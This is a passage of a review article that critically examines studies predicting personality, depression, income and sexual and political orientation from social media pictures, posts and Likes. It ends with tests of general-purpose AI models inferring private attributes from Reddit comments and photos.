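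Findings about colour are less consistent. Liu and colleagues found that extraverts chose more colourful pictures and neurotic users less colourful ones, while Segalin and colleagues reported the opposite for both. The results may differ partly because one team measured how far a picture was from grey and the other how far it was from an even mix of colours.

Instagram studies also disagree about colour. Branz and colleagues analysed 16,458 images from 179 students in Nuremberg and found that conscientious students posted more blue and less red. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Using computer vision techniques on Instagram to link users’ personalities and genders*, had used a very similar method, also on 179 university students, and found that conscientious users preferred red. Branz and colleagues suggest that the students' backgrounds or changing fashions in photo editing might explain the difference.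 It could also be due to chance, since the Nuremberg team tested some 260 correlations at the 5% level, and about 13 would pass even if the pictures had no connection with the students. Findings about content did recur across Instagram studies, with open-minded users posting more art and fewer social scenes, and extraverts posting more social scenes.

### Errors without a baseline

Several Instagram studies report prediction errors instead of correlations. In an early, much-cited study, Bruce Ferwerda and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 113 users and collected 22,398 of their pictures. They counted the faces and people in the pictures and measured hue, saturation and brightness, mainly to learn how people of different personalities use photo filters. According to Segalin and colleagues, the typical error of the predictions ranged from 0.66 for conscientiousness to 0.95 for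 neuroticism. Branz and colleagues report errors of 0.55 to 0.79 on a scale from 1 to 5.

These errors are less impressive than they sound, because most people score near the middle of a personality scale and always guessing the average also gives a small error. *How smart does your profile image look?* (Wei and Stillwell, 2016) compared a program's predictions with that kind of guessing, using the profile pictures of 1,122 Facebook users who had taken an intelligence test. The predictions correlated with the test scores at 0.27, but the typical error was 14.50 points, compared with 14.49 for giving everyone the average score. The program had some ability to rank people, but it estimated individual scores no better than guessing the average would have.

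Guessing the average age for every student in Branz and colleagues' study would typically have been off by 3.29 years. The program's predictions from photos were typically off by 2.88 years, about an eighth less. The program also predicted sex from the photos with an AUC of 0.78. As with text, photos revealed more about demographic facts than about character.

### Instagram photos and depression

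The best-known claim about photos is that they can reveal depression. For *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, Reece and Danforth (2017) recruited 166 Instagram users through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 71 of whom had a history of depression. The researchers collected all 43,950 of the users' photos and measured colour, filters, faces, comments, likes and how often each person posted.

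Photos from the depressed group were bluer, darker and greyer. They drew more comments but fewer likes, and more often contained a face, though with fewer faces per picture. Depressed users applied filters less often, and when they did, they favoured "Inkwell", which turns a photo black and white. People also rated how happy or sad the photos looked. These ratings predicted depression less well than the automatic measurements, and were unrelated to them.

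The research was widely reported as a computer beating doctors. The World Economic Forum's *This algorithm can spot depression by studying your Instagram posts* (2017) told readers that the algorithm might diagnose depression more effectively than doctors could. The comparison came from Reece and Danforth themselves, who set their model beside the pooled results of 118 studies of general practitioners working without questionnaires:

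| | General practitioners | Model, all posts | Model, only posts before first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed cases found | 51% | 70% | 32% |
| Healthy cases correctly cleared | 81% | 48% | 83% |
| "Depressed" verdicts that were right | 42% | 60% | 54% |

The model that used all posts found more of the depressed cases, but it also labelled more than half of the healthy ones as depressed. The 60% in the bottom row, the share of its "depressed" labels that were correct, depends on how common depression is in the sample. About 53% of the model's cases were depressed, against 22% of the doctors' patients. If the model had the same error rates on the doctors' patients, only about 27% of its "depressed" labels would be correct, compared with 42% of the doctors'.

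The model that used only posts made before diagnosis is a better test of inference beyond disclosure, because people who know their diagnosis may post in ways that reflect it. Among the doctors' patients, it would have been right in about 35% of the cases it labeled depressed, and it would have missed two thirds of the depressed patients. In the study's own sample, it was right about 64% of the time overall, against a baseline of about 62%.

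Reece and Danforth grouped the photos by user and day, so each "case" is one day of one user's photos, and someone who posted on 200 days counted 200 times. Photos by one person tend to look alike, so the 24,713 user-days in the full analysis provide far less evidence than 24,713 different people would. The study found real differences between two groups of Instagram users but did not show that photos can replace a doctor.

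Other work on pictures and depression has problems with its labels or samples. Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, found that users with signs of depression tended to show only their own face in profile pictures, with less positive emotion but no more negative emotion. That fits the lower face counts on Instagram. But the researchers estimated depression in these 4,132 users from their language, using a method they had first checked on 887 people who had answered surveys. *See and Read* (2019) used students' answers to a standard depression questionnaire and their Instagram posts from before the day they answered. In that sample, 60% had moderate or severe symptoms, which sets a high baseline for any prediction.

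### How well people judge a stranger's account

Human judges are a useful comparison because they take in a whole account at once. For *#Insta personality*, Osterholz, Mosel and Egloff (2022) took screenshots of 102 German Instagram accounts, each showing the profile header and up to 102 recent posts. They asked 100 psychology students to rate every user's personality, which took each student about two and a half hours. Each user and someone who knew them well, usually a friend, had also filled in a questionnaire about the user's personality, and the researchers averaged the two reports into a composite.

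| Correlation of judgements with | Composite, all 100 judges averaged | Self-report alone, all 100 judges averaged | Composite, a typical single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Openness | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The averaged judgements look accurate because the errors of 100 people partly cancel out. A typical student judging alone did much worse, with correlations that would put 54 to 58 of every 100 users on the correct side of the median. An employer who glances at an applicant's Instagram account is also judging alone.

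The lens model helps explain the errors. Students rated users with colourful, cheerful posts as emotionally stable (r = 0.61), but such posts had almost no relation to the composite score (0.12). They also rated users who posted flattering pictures of themselves as narcissistic (0.68), but the actual link was weak (0.20). They did better on openness, where attractive, professional-looking photos correlated equally with their ratings and with the composite score (both 0.31).

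The pictures may not fully explain these results. The screenshots also showed follower counts and a short biography, and a measure of activity that included the number of followers and posts was one of the best cues to extraversion and openness. The users were also a selected group. Osterholz and colleagues contacted 1,488 people to end up with 102, most of them women in their early twenties.

Wei and Stillwell found a similar mismatch when strangers guessed intelligence from profile pictures. The raters agreed closely, and their combined guesses correlated with the test scores at 0.24, slightly below the program's 0.27. They rated people who smiled or wore glasses as more intelligent, although neither was related to the test scores.

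### The dispute over reading faces

Glasses and smiles are also central to an argument about whether the face itself reveals private attributes. Most of the studies above used whatever a picture contained, but Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*, cropped their pictures to the face.

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 images of white Americans from a dating site, where users had stated which sex they were looking for. A neural network trained to recognise individual people converted each face into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression predicted sexual orientation from those numbers. The AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women with one image per person, and 0.91 and 0.83 with five. Human judges who saw one gay and one heterosexual person side by side correctly identified which was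 which 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

Wang and Kosinski also reported that gay men and women tended to have faces less typical of their sex, in both features and grooming. They said this was consistent with a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell, both then at Google, and the psychologist Alexander Todorov disputed this explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed in how often they wore make-up, glasses and beards. Answers to a few yes-or-no questions about such habits predicted sexual orientation nearly as well as the single-image model. They also argued that apparent differences in face shape could come from the camera angle. Heterosexual men more often photograph themselves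 from slightly below, which enlarges the chin and shortens the nose, and heterosexual women more often from above.

Wang and Kosinski had anticipated part of this objection. Their network had learned to match photos of the same person taken on different occasions, so it should largely ignore glasses, lighting and pose. They also argued that the danger to privacy is the same whether the information comes from bone structure or facial hair. That is true on a dating site, where someone hunting for gay men does not need to know why a program works. The explanation matters elsewhere, because if the program relies on how openly gay men present themselves on dating sites, it may fail on men who hide their orientation or on passport photos, where people have less control over the picture.

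John Leuner, then a student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 new dating-site photos in *A Replication Study* (2019). His network model reached 68% for men and 77% for women. The prediction held up, but men were harder to classify than women, the reverse of the original result. Leuner found no link between head angle and orientation, and his models' predictions were robust to deliberate changes in make-up, glasses and facial hair, which counts against the critics' specific examples. Yet a model given only heavily blurred faces, with little left but colour and brightness, reached 63% and 72%, about as good as a model based on measurements of facial shape. Much of the information evidently comes from something other than anatomy.

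In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski tested whether a program could tell liberals from conservatives, using photos of more than a million people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Britain and Canada. Shown one of each, the program told them apart correctly 72% of the time, and 69% when both were of the same age, sex and ethnicity. People were right 55% of the time. Predictions based only on head position, expression, glasses and facial hair were right 59% of the time, so the visible habits Kosinski measured explained only part of the result. The rest could still come from habits he did not measure, such as skin care or the choice of photo.

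Kosinski, Poruz Khambatta and Wang (2024) gave the best answer to that objection in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces*. They photographed 591 people in a laboratory under standard conditions, with neutral expressions and no jewellery or make-up. After they removed the effects of age, sex and ethnicity, the program's predictions correlated with answers to a political questionnaire at 0.22, and human raters' predictions at 0.21. A correlation of 0.22 puts about 57 people in 100 on the correct side of the median. Some signal remained when people could not choose how to present themselves, but it was much weaker than in everyday photos. The smaller sample may explain part of the drop, since the 2021 program learned from over a million faces.

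## Pictures, text and Likes compared

In the studies described so far, one profile picture predicted personality about half as well as a user's Likes or posts. But the studies covered different people, and a user has one profile picture but may have hundreds of Likes and thousands of written words. A fair comparison would use the same people and the same measure for all three types of data. The few studies that come close to this suggest that Likes and posts are about equally informative about personality, that posts are more informative about income, and that pictures are usually the least informative. The three types also provide overlapping information, so combining them helps less than one might expect.

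### Likes against posts

The myPersonality volunteers allow a reasonable comparison of how well Likes and posts predict personality, as long as the questionnaires are equally long, and the two then perform about equally well. With the 20-item form, predictions from Likes and from the language model of Park and colleagues both correlated with self-reports at 0.34 on average. With the 100-item form, the language model reached 0.41. For Likes, Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, list correlations of 0.38 to 0.51 from the study by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, an average of 0.43. The figure in the original paper is higher, at 0.56, probably because Youyou and colleagues corrected it for noise in the questionnaire.

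Status updates predict income clearly better than Likes do. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used a survey company to recruit Americans in early 2015, who reported their total income for the previous year and gave access to their page Likes and status updates. After the researchers removed people who had failed an attention check or had too few Likes or words, 2,623 participants remained, with an average of 822 Likes and 18,377 words each. The researchers compressed the Likes to 300 components and the words and phrases to 700, then predicted income in much the same way as Kosinski and colleagues had predicted age.

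| Information used | Correlation with reported income |
|---|---|
| Likes | 0.27 |
| Posts | 0.41 |
| Likes and posts | 0.43 |
| Age, sex, ethnicity, education, industry and the typical income of the zip code | 0.42 |
| The same facts, plus Likes | 0.42 |
| The same facts, plus posts | 0.48 |
| The same facts, plus Likes and posts | 0.48 |

Posts alone would put about 63 people in 100 on the correct side of the median income, and Likes alone about 59. Likes would add nothing about income for someone who already knew the basic facts about a person. They seem to reveal income mainly by revealing things like education and age. Posts do add information beyond those basic facts. People with higher incomes wrote more often about "vacation", "flight" and "airport", and people with lower incomes more often wrote "I need" and "bored".

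The method may have put Likes at a disadvantage. Matz and colleagues derived their components from the much larger myPersonality data, which ended in 2012, and then applied them to people recruited in 2015. The components could not include a page created in 2014, whereas a word such as "vacation" still meant the same thing in 2015.

This study is also a better test of inference beyond disclosure than the studies of politics and sexual orientation, because Matz and colleagues asked every participant for their income instead of relying on people who had put it on their profiles. Few people would have done so. The study cites research showing that fewer than 10% of online dating users state their income.

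### What a second source can add

Using Likes as well as posts raised the correlation with income only from 0.41 to 0.43, because combining two sources improves predictions only to the extent that their errors differ.

Researchers call the combining of predictions from several modalities fusion. The simplest way to do it is to put two predictions on the same scale and add them. Suppose each prediction correlates with the truth at r, and the two predictions correlate with each other at c. If each has a variance of 1, their sum has a covariance of 2r with the truth and a variance of 2 + 2c. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives

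fused r = 2r / √(2 + 2c) = r × √(2 / (1 + c))

With r = 0.30 for each prediction, fusion has these effects:

| Correlation between the two predictions | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fused r | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Correct side of the median | 64% | 62% | 61% | 60% | 60% |

Adding a second source gives only about four more correct classifications per 100 people, even if it is independent of the first. If the two correlate at 0.5, the gain is between one and two. Adding more sources of the same kind soon stops helping. An unlimited number of predictions, each with r = 0.30 and any two of them correlated at 0.5, would together reach only r = 0.42, the same as two independent predictions.

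When one source is more accurate than the other, the best possible combination is given by

(fused r)² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

where a and b are the two accuracies. For the income study, a is 0.41 and b is 0.27. Independent sources would have reached 0.49. The actual 0.43 implies that the predictions from Likes and posts correlated at roughly 0.36. This is only an estimate, because Matz and colleagues fitted one model to all the components instead of fusing two finished predictions. The cues themselves show some of the overlap. One of the Likes most typical of high earners was the Cosmopolitan, a Las Vegas hotel, and one of the words most typical of them was "Vegas". Someone who likes the hotel's page and then posts about the trip has given the same evidence twice.

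The formula also implies that the weaker source adds nothing when the correlation between the two predictions equals the ratio of their accuracies, here 0.27 / 0.41, or 0.66. For a typical language model with r = 0.38 and a single profile picture with r = 0.17, that correlation is 0.45.

All of these are best cases, because they assume that each source gets the best possible weight. In practice the program has to estimate the weights from limited data. Giving equal weight to a prediction with r = 0.30 and to pure noise would lower r to 0.21.

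### Pictures and words from the same accounts

Skowron, Tkalčič and colleagues (2016), in *Fusing Social Media Cues*, collected both tweets and Instagram images from 62 Americans who had also answered a 44-item personality questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, the typical error in predicting personality was 0.83 with Instagram images alone, 0.75 with the words of tweets alone, and 0.66 with everything combined, including image captions and follower counts.

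For these 62 people, a program that analysed their pictures did almost no better than guessing the mean score for everyone. The paper's table gives the average error from guessing the mean as 1.14, which makes the pictures look useful, but the five figures in that row, one for each trait, average 0.84.

The combined result is harder to believe. It corresponds to correlations averaging 0.64, which would take between four and five independent sources with r = 0.30 each. Skowron and colleagues tried 11 combinations of data on very few people. They also selected cues before fitting the model, and do not say whether they excluded the people they later tested it on. If they did not, the test would overstate the model's accuracy.

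Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used a larger sample in *Beyond the Words*. They recruited 3,162 users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, from a medical school in Anhui Province, and kept 1,804 after discarding careless questionnaires and accounts with little original text. They collected each user's latest 100 posts, profile picture, emoticons and exchanges with other users. One model scored each source separately, and a second learned how to weigh the scores. The combination was more accurate than any single source.

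Exchanges in the comments proved particularly useful. Wei and colleagues describe a woman who posted sweet selfies with a smiling emoticon, then replied angrily to the comments. A model with access only to her own posts would have rated her as agreeable. Replies may be harder to curate than selfies, so they can contain evidence missing from the more polished parts of an account.

The accuracy figures are inflated, however, because Wei and colleagues counted only users whose scores were more than one standard deviation from the mean. These users are the easiest to classify and make up about a quarter of the sample. With 30% of users held back for testing, each trait was tested on roughly 140 people. Among these extreme users, 96% of those to whom the model gave a probability above 0.9 of being highly conscientious really were. But about 20% of the users with middling scores also received a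 probability above 0.9. They made up about 15% of the whole sample, more than the 13% who were highly conscientious.

Adding pictures can also lower accuracy. In *I Know Where You Are Coming From*, Yang, Farseev and Filchenkov (2020) tried to tell extroverts from introverts among 10,252 Facebook users and 2,795 Twitter users, using what the users had publicly shared as the correct answers. They tested three standard methods and reported the F-score, which combines the share of "extrovert" labels that are right with the share of extroverts found, and has a maximum of 1.

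| Platform and method | Text | Images | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, linear regression | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Facebook, support vector machine | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Facebook, boosted decision trees | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Twitter, linear regression | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Twitter, support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Twitter, boosted decision trees | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

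Adding images to text lowered the score in three of the six cases, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. With linear regression on Facebook, the combination scored lower than either source alone. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combined data significantly outperform single sources, a conclusion based mainly on the 0.69 score. Adding images doubled the measurements per user from 200 to 400, which gave the models more chances to learn coincidences.

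Even the F-score of 0.69 may not be impressive. Yang and colleagues do not say which version of the F-score they used. If it was the usual version, calculated for one group, a program that called every Facebook user an extrovert would also have scored 0.69.

These are all older, purpose-built models, and general-purpose AI models that take in text and images together are a separate case.

### Posted, liked and profile pictures

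Social media users post pictures, mark other people's as favourites, and choose one as a profile picture. Samani and colleagues compared these three kinds of picture for 300 members of the photo-sharing site Flickr who had answered a personality questionnaire, using 72,997 posted images, 60,001 favourites and 295 profile pictures.

Posted images gave the best predictions overall, particularly for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Liked images matched them only for neuroticism. Profile pictures were most useful for conscientiousness and least useful for agreeableness. They did surprisingly well given that each user had only one, compared with an average of 247 posted images, so a single profile picture was much more informative than a single posted or liked image. This matters for privacy because profile pictures are usually public even when the rest of an account is private. However,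 the users were paying members of a site for keen photographers, and their pictures may express more of their personality than most people's do.

Guntuku, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Studying Personality through the Content of Posted and Liked Images on Twitter*, found that combining posted and liked images significantly improved predictions. Their larger experiment covered about 1.5 million images from about 4,000 users. Samani and colleagues also found gains from combining the three kinds of picture for 334 people who used both Flickr and Twitter. The gains were larger on Flickr, and the researchers suggest that posting and liking are more distinct there, while people on Twitter like much the same things as they post. This fits the fusion formula, in which sources that overlap less add more to each other. Combining the two platforms improved predictions slightly for every trait except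 extraversion.

### What the pooled results add

In their meta-analysis *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018) found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. In another meta-analysis, *Predicting Individual Characteristics from Digital Traces on Social Media*, the same researchers found correlations of 0.34 for personality overall, 0.37 for psychological well-being and 0.29 for intelligence. Marengo and Montag's meta-analysis, which included only Facebook studies, also found 0.34 for personality.

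The agreement between the three analyses counts for less because Marengo worked on all of them and they draw on many of the same studies. Of the 23 studies in the Facebook analysis, 17 used myPersonality data. Still, 0.34 is a fair summary of what purpose-built models achieved. By comparison, two short Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at about 0.75. Marengo and Montag conclude that the predictions may be useful for describing groups but not for assessing individuals.

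Their analysis supports the finding that Likes and posts predict about equally well. Studies that used Likes were not significantly more accurate than studies that did not, and the same was true of language. Only three of the 23 studies used pictures, too few for a test. Settanni and colleagues, who also covered other platforms, did test pictures and found no significant difference.

All three analyses found that accuracy improves when a study uses several types of data. In the Facebook analysis, the correlation was higher by 0.24 in such studies. This is a suspiciously large gain, since two independent sources with r = 0.30 each would gain only 0.12. The individual results in Marengo and Montag's table help to explain it:

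- Seven of the 23 studies used several types of data, and five of those seven included demographic facts such as age and sex. Users often state these on their profiles, so part of the gain came from disclosed attributes.
- The three most accurate studies, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.67, all combined demographics, activity counts and language. They had only 167, 250 and 537 participants, and two of them tested the model on the same people they had fitted it to.
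- One study combined Likes, language and pictures from 5,670 people without adding demographics. Its correlations average 0.17, half of what other teams achieved with Likes or language alone.

Marengo and Montag found no significant overall difference between studies that tested their models on new people and studies that did not, but a comparison of 23 very different studies could easily miss a real difference. The pooled gain is decent evidence that knowing someone's age and sex improves predictions, but poor evidence that adding pictures to text does.

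### Why the figures for people and computers do not compare

*Digital data and personality* (Hinds and Joinson, 2024) pooled studies of personality judgements made by people and by computer models. Across 30 samples covering 24,124 people, the correlation between human judgements and self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. For computer models, the average correlation was 0.30, across 534 results from 42 studies.

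The two figures don't show that people judge personality better than computers do, because they come from separate sets of studies, one mostly from psychology and the other mostly from computer science, with different people and different material to judge. Some of the computer studies used videos or smartphone data, which Hinds and Joinson found were associated with lower accuracy, as were several of the platforms. Both people and programs judge more accurately when the material is more revealing.

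A pooled accuracy figure for human judges also depends on how many raters each study averaged. As in the Instagram study by Osterholz and colleagues, the average of many ratings is much more accurate than a typical single judge's rating.

In the studies by Youyou and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, programs judged users slightly more accurately than the users' friends did, though the friends answered only a short questionnaire, which probably helped the programs. These results do not support the idea that people have a large advantage over programs.

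### Do pictures and text show the same personality?

In *Deep Inference of Personality Traits by Integrating Image and Word Use*, Cucurull, Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) concluded that personality remains "invariant" between text and images, the strongest claim that the two reveal the same personality. If so, photos would reveal the personality of someone who never writes online, just as posts reveal that of a talkative user.

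Cucurull and colleagues started from a study by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who had compared bloggers' word use with their answers to a personality questionnaire. For each trait, they took 11 words associated with high scores and 11 associated with low scores. For extraversion, the high-scoring words included "party", "crowd" and "dancing", and the low-scoring words included "cats", "books" and "knitting". They then collected about 1,100 Instagram images tagged with each word, 121,000 in all. They labelled each image by its tag, so a photo tagged "party" counted as high extraversion regardless of who had posted it.

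A neural network trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest correctly distinguished high from low scores on personality traits 71.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 69.6% for neuroticism to 77.7% for extraversion.

The network learned that photos tagged "party" look different from photos tagged "knitting". But none of the Instagram users answered a questionnaire, so the 71.9% does not measure how well the network judged anyone's personality. Cucurull and colleagues argue that images and words go together because both depend on personality. A simpler explanation is that hashtags describe photos, so an introvert who photographs a party will also tag it "party".

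If Ruth tagged a photo of the evening sky "sunset", the tag would count as evidence of low neuroticism. If she tagged her lunch at the hospital "stressful" the next day, that would count as evidence of high neuroticism, even though her personality would not have changed overnight. The photos that the network linked most strongly to high neuroticism were of pets, probably because "lazy" was one of the words for that trait and people use it for sleeping dogs.

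The study tested whether a network could predict a tag from an image, but not whether the tag predicts the user's personality. For a balanced yes-or-no question, 71.9% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the network's answer and the tag. Suppose the tag correlates with the user's trait at 0.20, a figure invented for illustration. If the tag is the only connection between image and trait, the network's answer correlates with the trait at 0.44 × 0.20, or about 0.09. The network would then place 53 people in 100 on the correct side of the median.

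Cucurull and colleagues claim only to infer the trait that a single image conveys, not a user's whole personality. They suggest that analysing all of a user's images could give a fuller profile, but more images with the same kind of label would not connect the conveyed traits to the user's actual personality.

To test the claim properly, researchers would need people who had answered a questionnaire and posted both text and pictures, so they could check whether predictions from the two sources agreed. But if two predictions each correlate with a trait at 0.30 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at only 0.09 (0.30 × 0.30), so a much higher correlation means that something besides the trait affects both. In the income study, income alone would make the predictions from Likes and posts correlate at about 0.11, but the estimate above was 0.36. Age, education and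 sex probably account for much of the difference, because they affect both what people like and what they write.

Part of the work by Samani and colleagues has a weakness related to that of the invariance study. The 334 people who used both Flickr and Twitter had not answered a questionnaire, so the researchers estimated their personality from their tweets. Liu and colleagues did the same for most of their users, as did Guntuku, Lin and colleagues in their larger experiment. A picture model trained on such estimates can learn only what pictures have in common with text. Anything that only the pictures reveal counts as an error, so this design cannot show whether pictures add to text.

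Unlike Cucurull and colleagues, Samani and colleagues checked their estimates against questionnaires. They trained picture models on the estimates from tweets, then tested them on the 300 Flickr users who had answered a questionnaire. These models did about as well as models trained on questionnaire answers. The signal that pictures and tweets share is therefore somewhat related to how people describe themselves, though age or sex could explain part of this relationship.

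## Tests of general-purpose AI models on text and images

A general-purpose AI model needs no training data for the task, as the earlier tests on Facebook posts showed. It can also connect a detail that occurs only once with facts about the world from its training text, whereas purpose-built models rely on cues that many people in the training group share.

Someone who complains on a forum about having to work on Patriots' Day probably lives in New England, because Massachusetts and Maine keep this April holiday and most American states do not. Someone who posts a photo of a cat asleep beside a wall socket whose holes look like a smiling face probably lives in Denmark, because few other countries use sockets of that shape. Neither inference is certain, and the photo, for example, could have been taken in a holiday flat.

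This kind of reasoning works better for facts than for personality. GPT-4's personality ratings from Facebook posts correlated with self-reports at only 0.31. The tests below mostly concern facts such as age, home and job, and report the percentage of correct answers, which depends heavily on which cases the researchers counted.

### Reddit comments

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, used 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had written between 2012 and early 2016, in forums where people tend to talk about themselves. The researchers read the comments, noted whatever they could work out about eight attributes, and rated how certain they were of each inference and how hard it was to make. They could use search engines and see the name of each forum, which the models could not. The work took about 112 hours and produced 1,066 labels that the researchers considered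 at least "quite certain".

Nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, then received the same comments with a fixed prompt. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Larger models generally did better. Llama 2 matched 51% in its smallest version and 66% in its largest. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 was about 240 times faster than the human readers and 100 times cheaper. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

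The 85.5% figure covers only cases in which a human reader had already found enough evidence for a confident label. With 520 users and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers were confident of about a quarter of them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much GPT-4 could infer about a typical user. It also measures agreement with human readers of the same comments, so a model got credit for repeating a reader's mistake.

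Accuracy by difficulty grade is better evidence of inference beyond disclosure, and it fell only slightly when users had not stated the fact. About a quarter of the original labels were in the easiest grade, where the comments more or less stated the fact. For five attributes, including location, age and income, GPT-4 was right on 85% of these labels and 78% of those in the next two grades. It was right on 84% of those in the fourth grade, where the human readers often had to look something up, such as a local drink, and on 69% of the few hardest labels.

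*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) later avoided the problem of labels that come from readers by using the age and sex that users gave in the tag beside their username. It tested the same direct method with GPT-4o on 208 real Reddit users from the PANDORA collection. The researchers removed comments that directly disclosed age or sex. The model was right about 92% of the time. This is strong evidence for those two attributes, although an age range counted as right if it contained the true age, and the users had written 450 comments each on average. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o too.

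### Photos that do not show the person

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues repeated the exercise with Reddit photos, such as pictures of rooms and kitchens. They chose mostly photos without people, because earlier image tests had measured little more than whether a program could recognise a person's sex or age from their body. They labelled each photo without looking at the user's comments. They then checked the user's last 100 comments and kept only the 554 labels that the comments did not contradict.

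OpenAI's GPT-4V matched 77.6% of the human labels, the best result among the seven models tested. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, matched 66.4%, and Google's Gemini Pro matched 60.8%. All seven models are now several generations old. GPT-4V processed the photos in five minutes for $12, while the human labelling took about 40 hours and cost $1,400.

| Share of labels matched | GPT-4, comments | GPT-4V, photos |
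|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 69.2% |
| Home location | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Where the photo was taken | not tested | 79.3% |
| Age | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 77.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 77.8% |
| Income | 62.5% | 46.3% |

The columns do not show whether comments or photos reveal more, because each covers only the cases where labellers found evidence in that material. Home location was also scored leniently, since naming the right country was enough. GPT-4V named the right city or state only about 59% of the time, or about 65% when it could zoom in on small details such as a letter on a fridge.

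The 94.5% accuracy for sex is surprisingly high for photos that mostly contain no people. A labeller and a model might both see a tidy, pastel bedroom and guess that a woman lives there. If the user's comments never mentioned their sex, nothing contradicted the label, and the model was marked correct for sharing the labeller's stereotype. Some of these guesses will be right, but the test doesn't measure how many.

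Human labels of photos are also unreliable because annotators miss some visible attributes. In *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?* (2026), Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues gave 8,000 photos to small versions of three open models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. They asked the models whether each of 67 attributes, such as hair colour, was visible, but not what its value was. The models reported attributes more often than the human annotators had. The researchers then rechecked samples of 50 photos in which all three models reported an attribute and the annotator had not. The models were right in 64% of these cases for age group but only 18% for gender. Many of their errors involved statues, drawings and dolls.

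### Text alone against text with images

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures what pictures add to text from the same user, which neither Reddit test does. It uses PRISM, a benchmark of more than 500 invented users, each with two or three illustrated posts and articles on topics that interest them. The researchers tested Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok and three Chinese models, Qwen, Doubao and GLM. Two AI judges compared each answer with the user's profile and scored it from 0 to 100. The table gives the average over the six models.

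| Attribute | Text alone | Text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 18.5 | 92.9 |
| Age | 7.2 | 44.0 |
| Appearance | 4.4 | 28.5 |
| Occupation | 59.2 | 72.2 |
| Health | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Education | 6.6 | 13.6 |
| Religion | 49.1 | 53.4 |
| Relationship status | 22.4 | 23.4 |
| Shopping habits | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| Income | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Location | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| Hobbies | 70.2 | 61.6 |

Most of the gain came from sex, age and appearance, which a photo shows directly. The average score for the other nine attributes rose only from 36 to 39. Li and colleagues emphasise that images raised the appearance score by more than 550%, but that score was still under 30.

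Guessing sex at random would score about 50, but the models averaged 18.5 from text alone, and Doubao scored only 4.2. The models probably often gave no answer, which the judges scored as zero, because a model that answered every time would have to know the right answer to be wrong that often. Replacing the missing answers with random guesses would have raised the text score to between 50 and 59, depending on how many of the given answers were right. Images would then have added about 34 to 43 points, instead of 74.

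The same problem affects income, for which no model scored above 6. GPT-4 matched 62.5% of the income labels in the Reddit comments, but the readers had first selected the users whose comments gave some indication of income. PRISM counted every user, including those whose posts contained no clue.

Adding images lowered the score most clearly for hobbies. PRISM's text generator built the users' topics of interest partly from their hobbies, so the text came close to stating the hobbies, and the images may have distracted the models. The procedure also changed when images were added. One model analysed the text, another analysed the pictures, and a third combined their findings, so some of the change in score may come from the extra steps.

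Li and colleagues also gave a random subset of the users to 20 graduate students in computer science, who could use search engines and AI models. The students took 486 minutes, while the four AI models they were compared with took 57 to 196 minutes. The students' average score was 37.1. The paper reports averages from 47.5 for GLM to 54.3 for Gemini, but the twelve scores it lists for each model give lower averages, from 39.1 to 49.2. By these lower averages, Gemini was still clearly ahead of the students, but GLM was ahead by only two points.

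The students scored higher than every model on education (35 against at most 18.5) and relationship status (30 against at most 23). The models scored far higher on occupation and hobbies. On hobbies, they scored about 50 or more against the students' 17, perhaps because they wrote longer lists. The comparison supports the claim that models are faster than people, but is weak evidence that they are much more accurate.

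### What invented users can and cannot show

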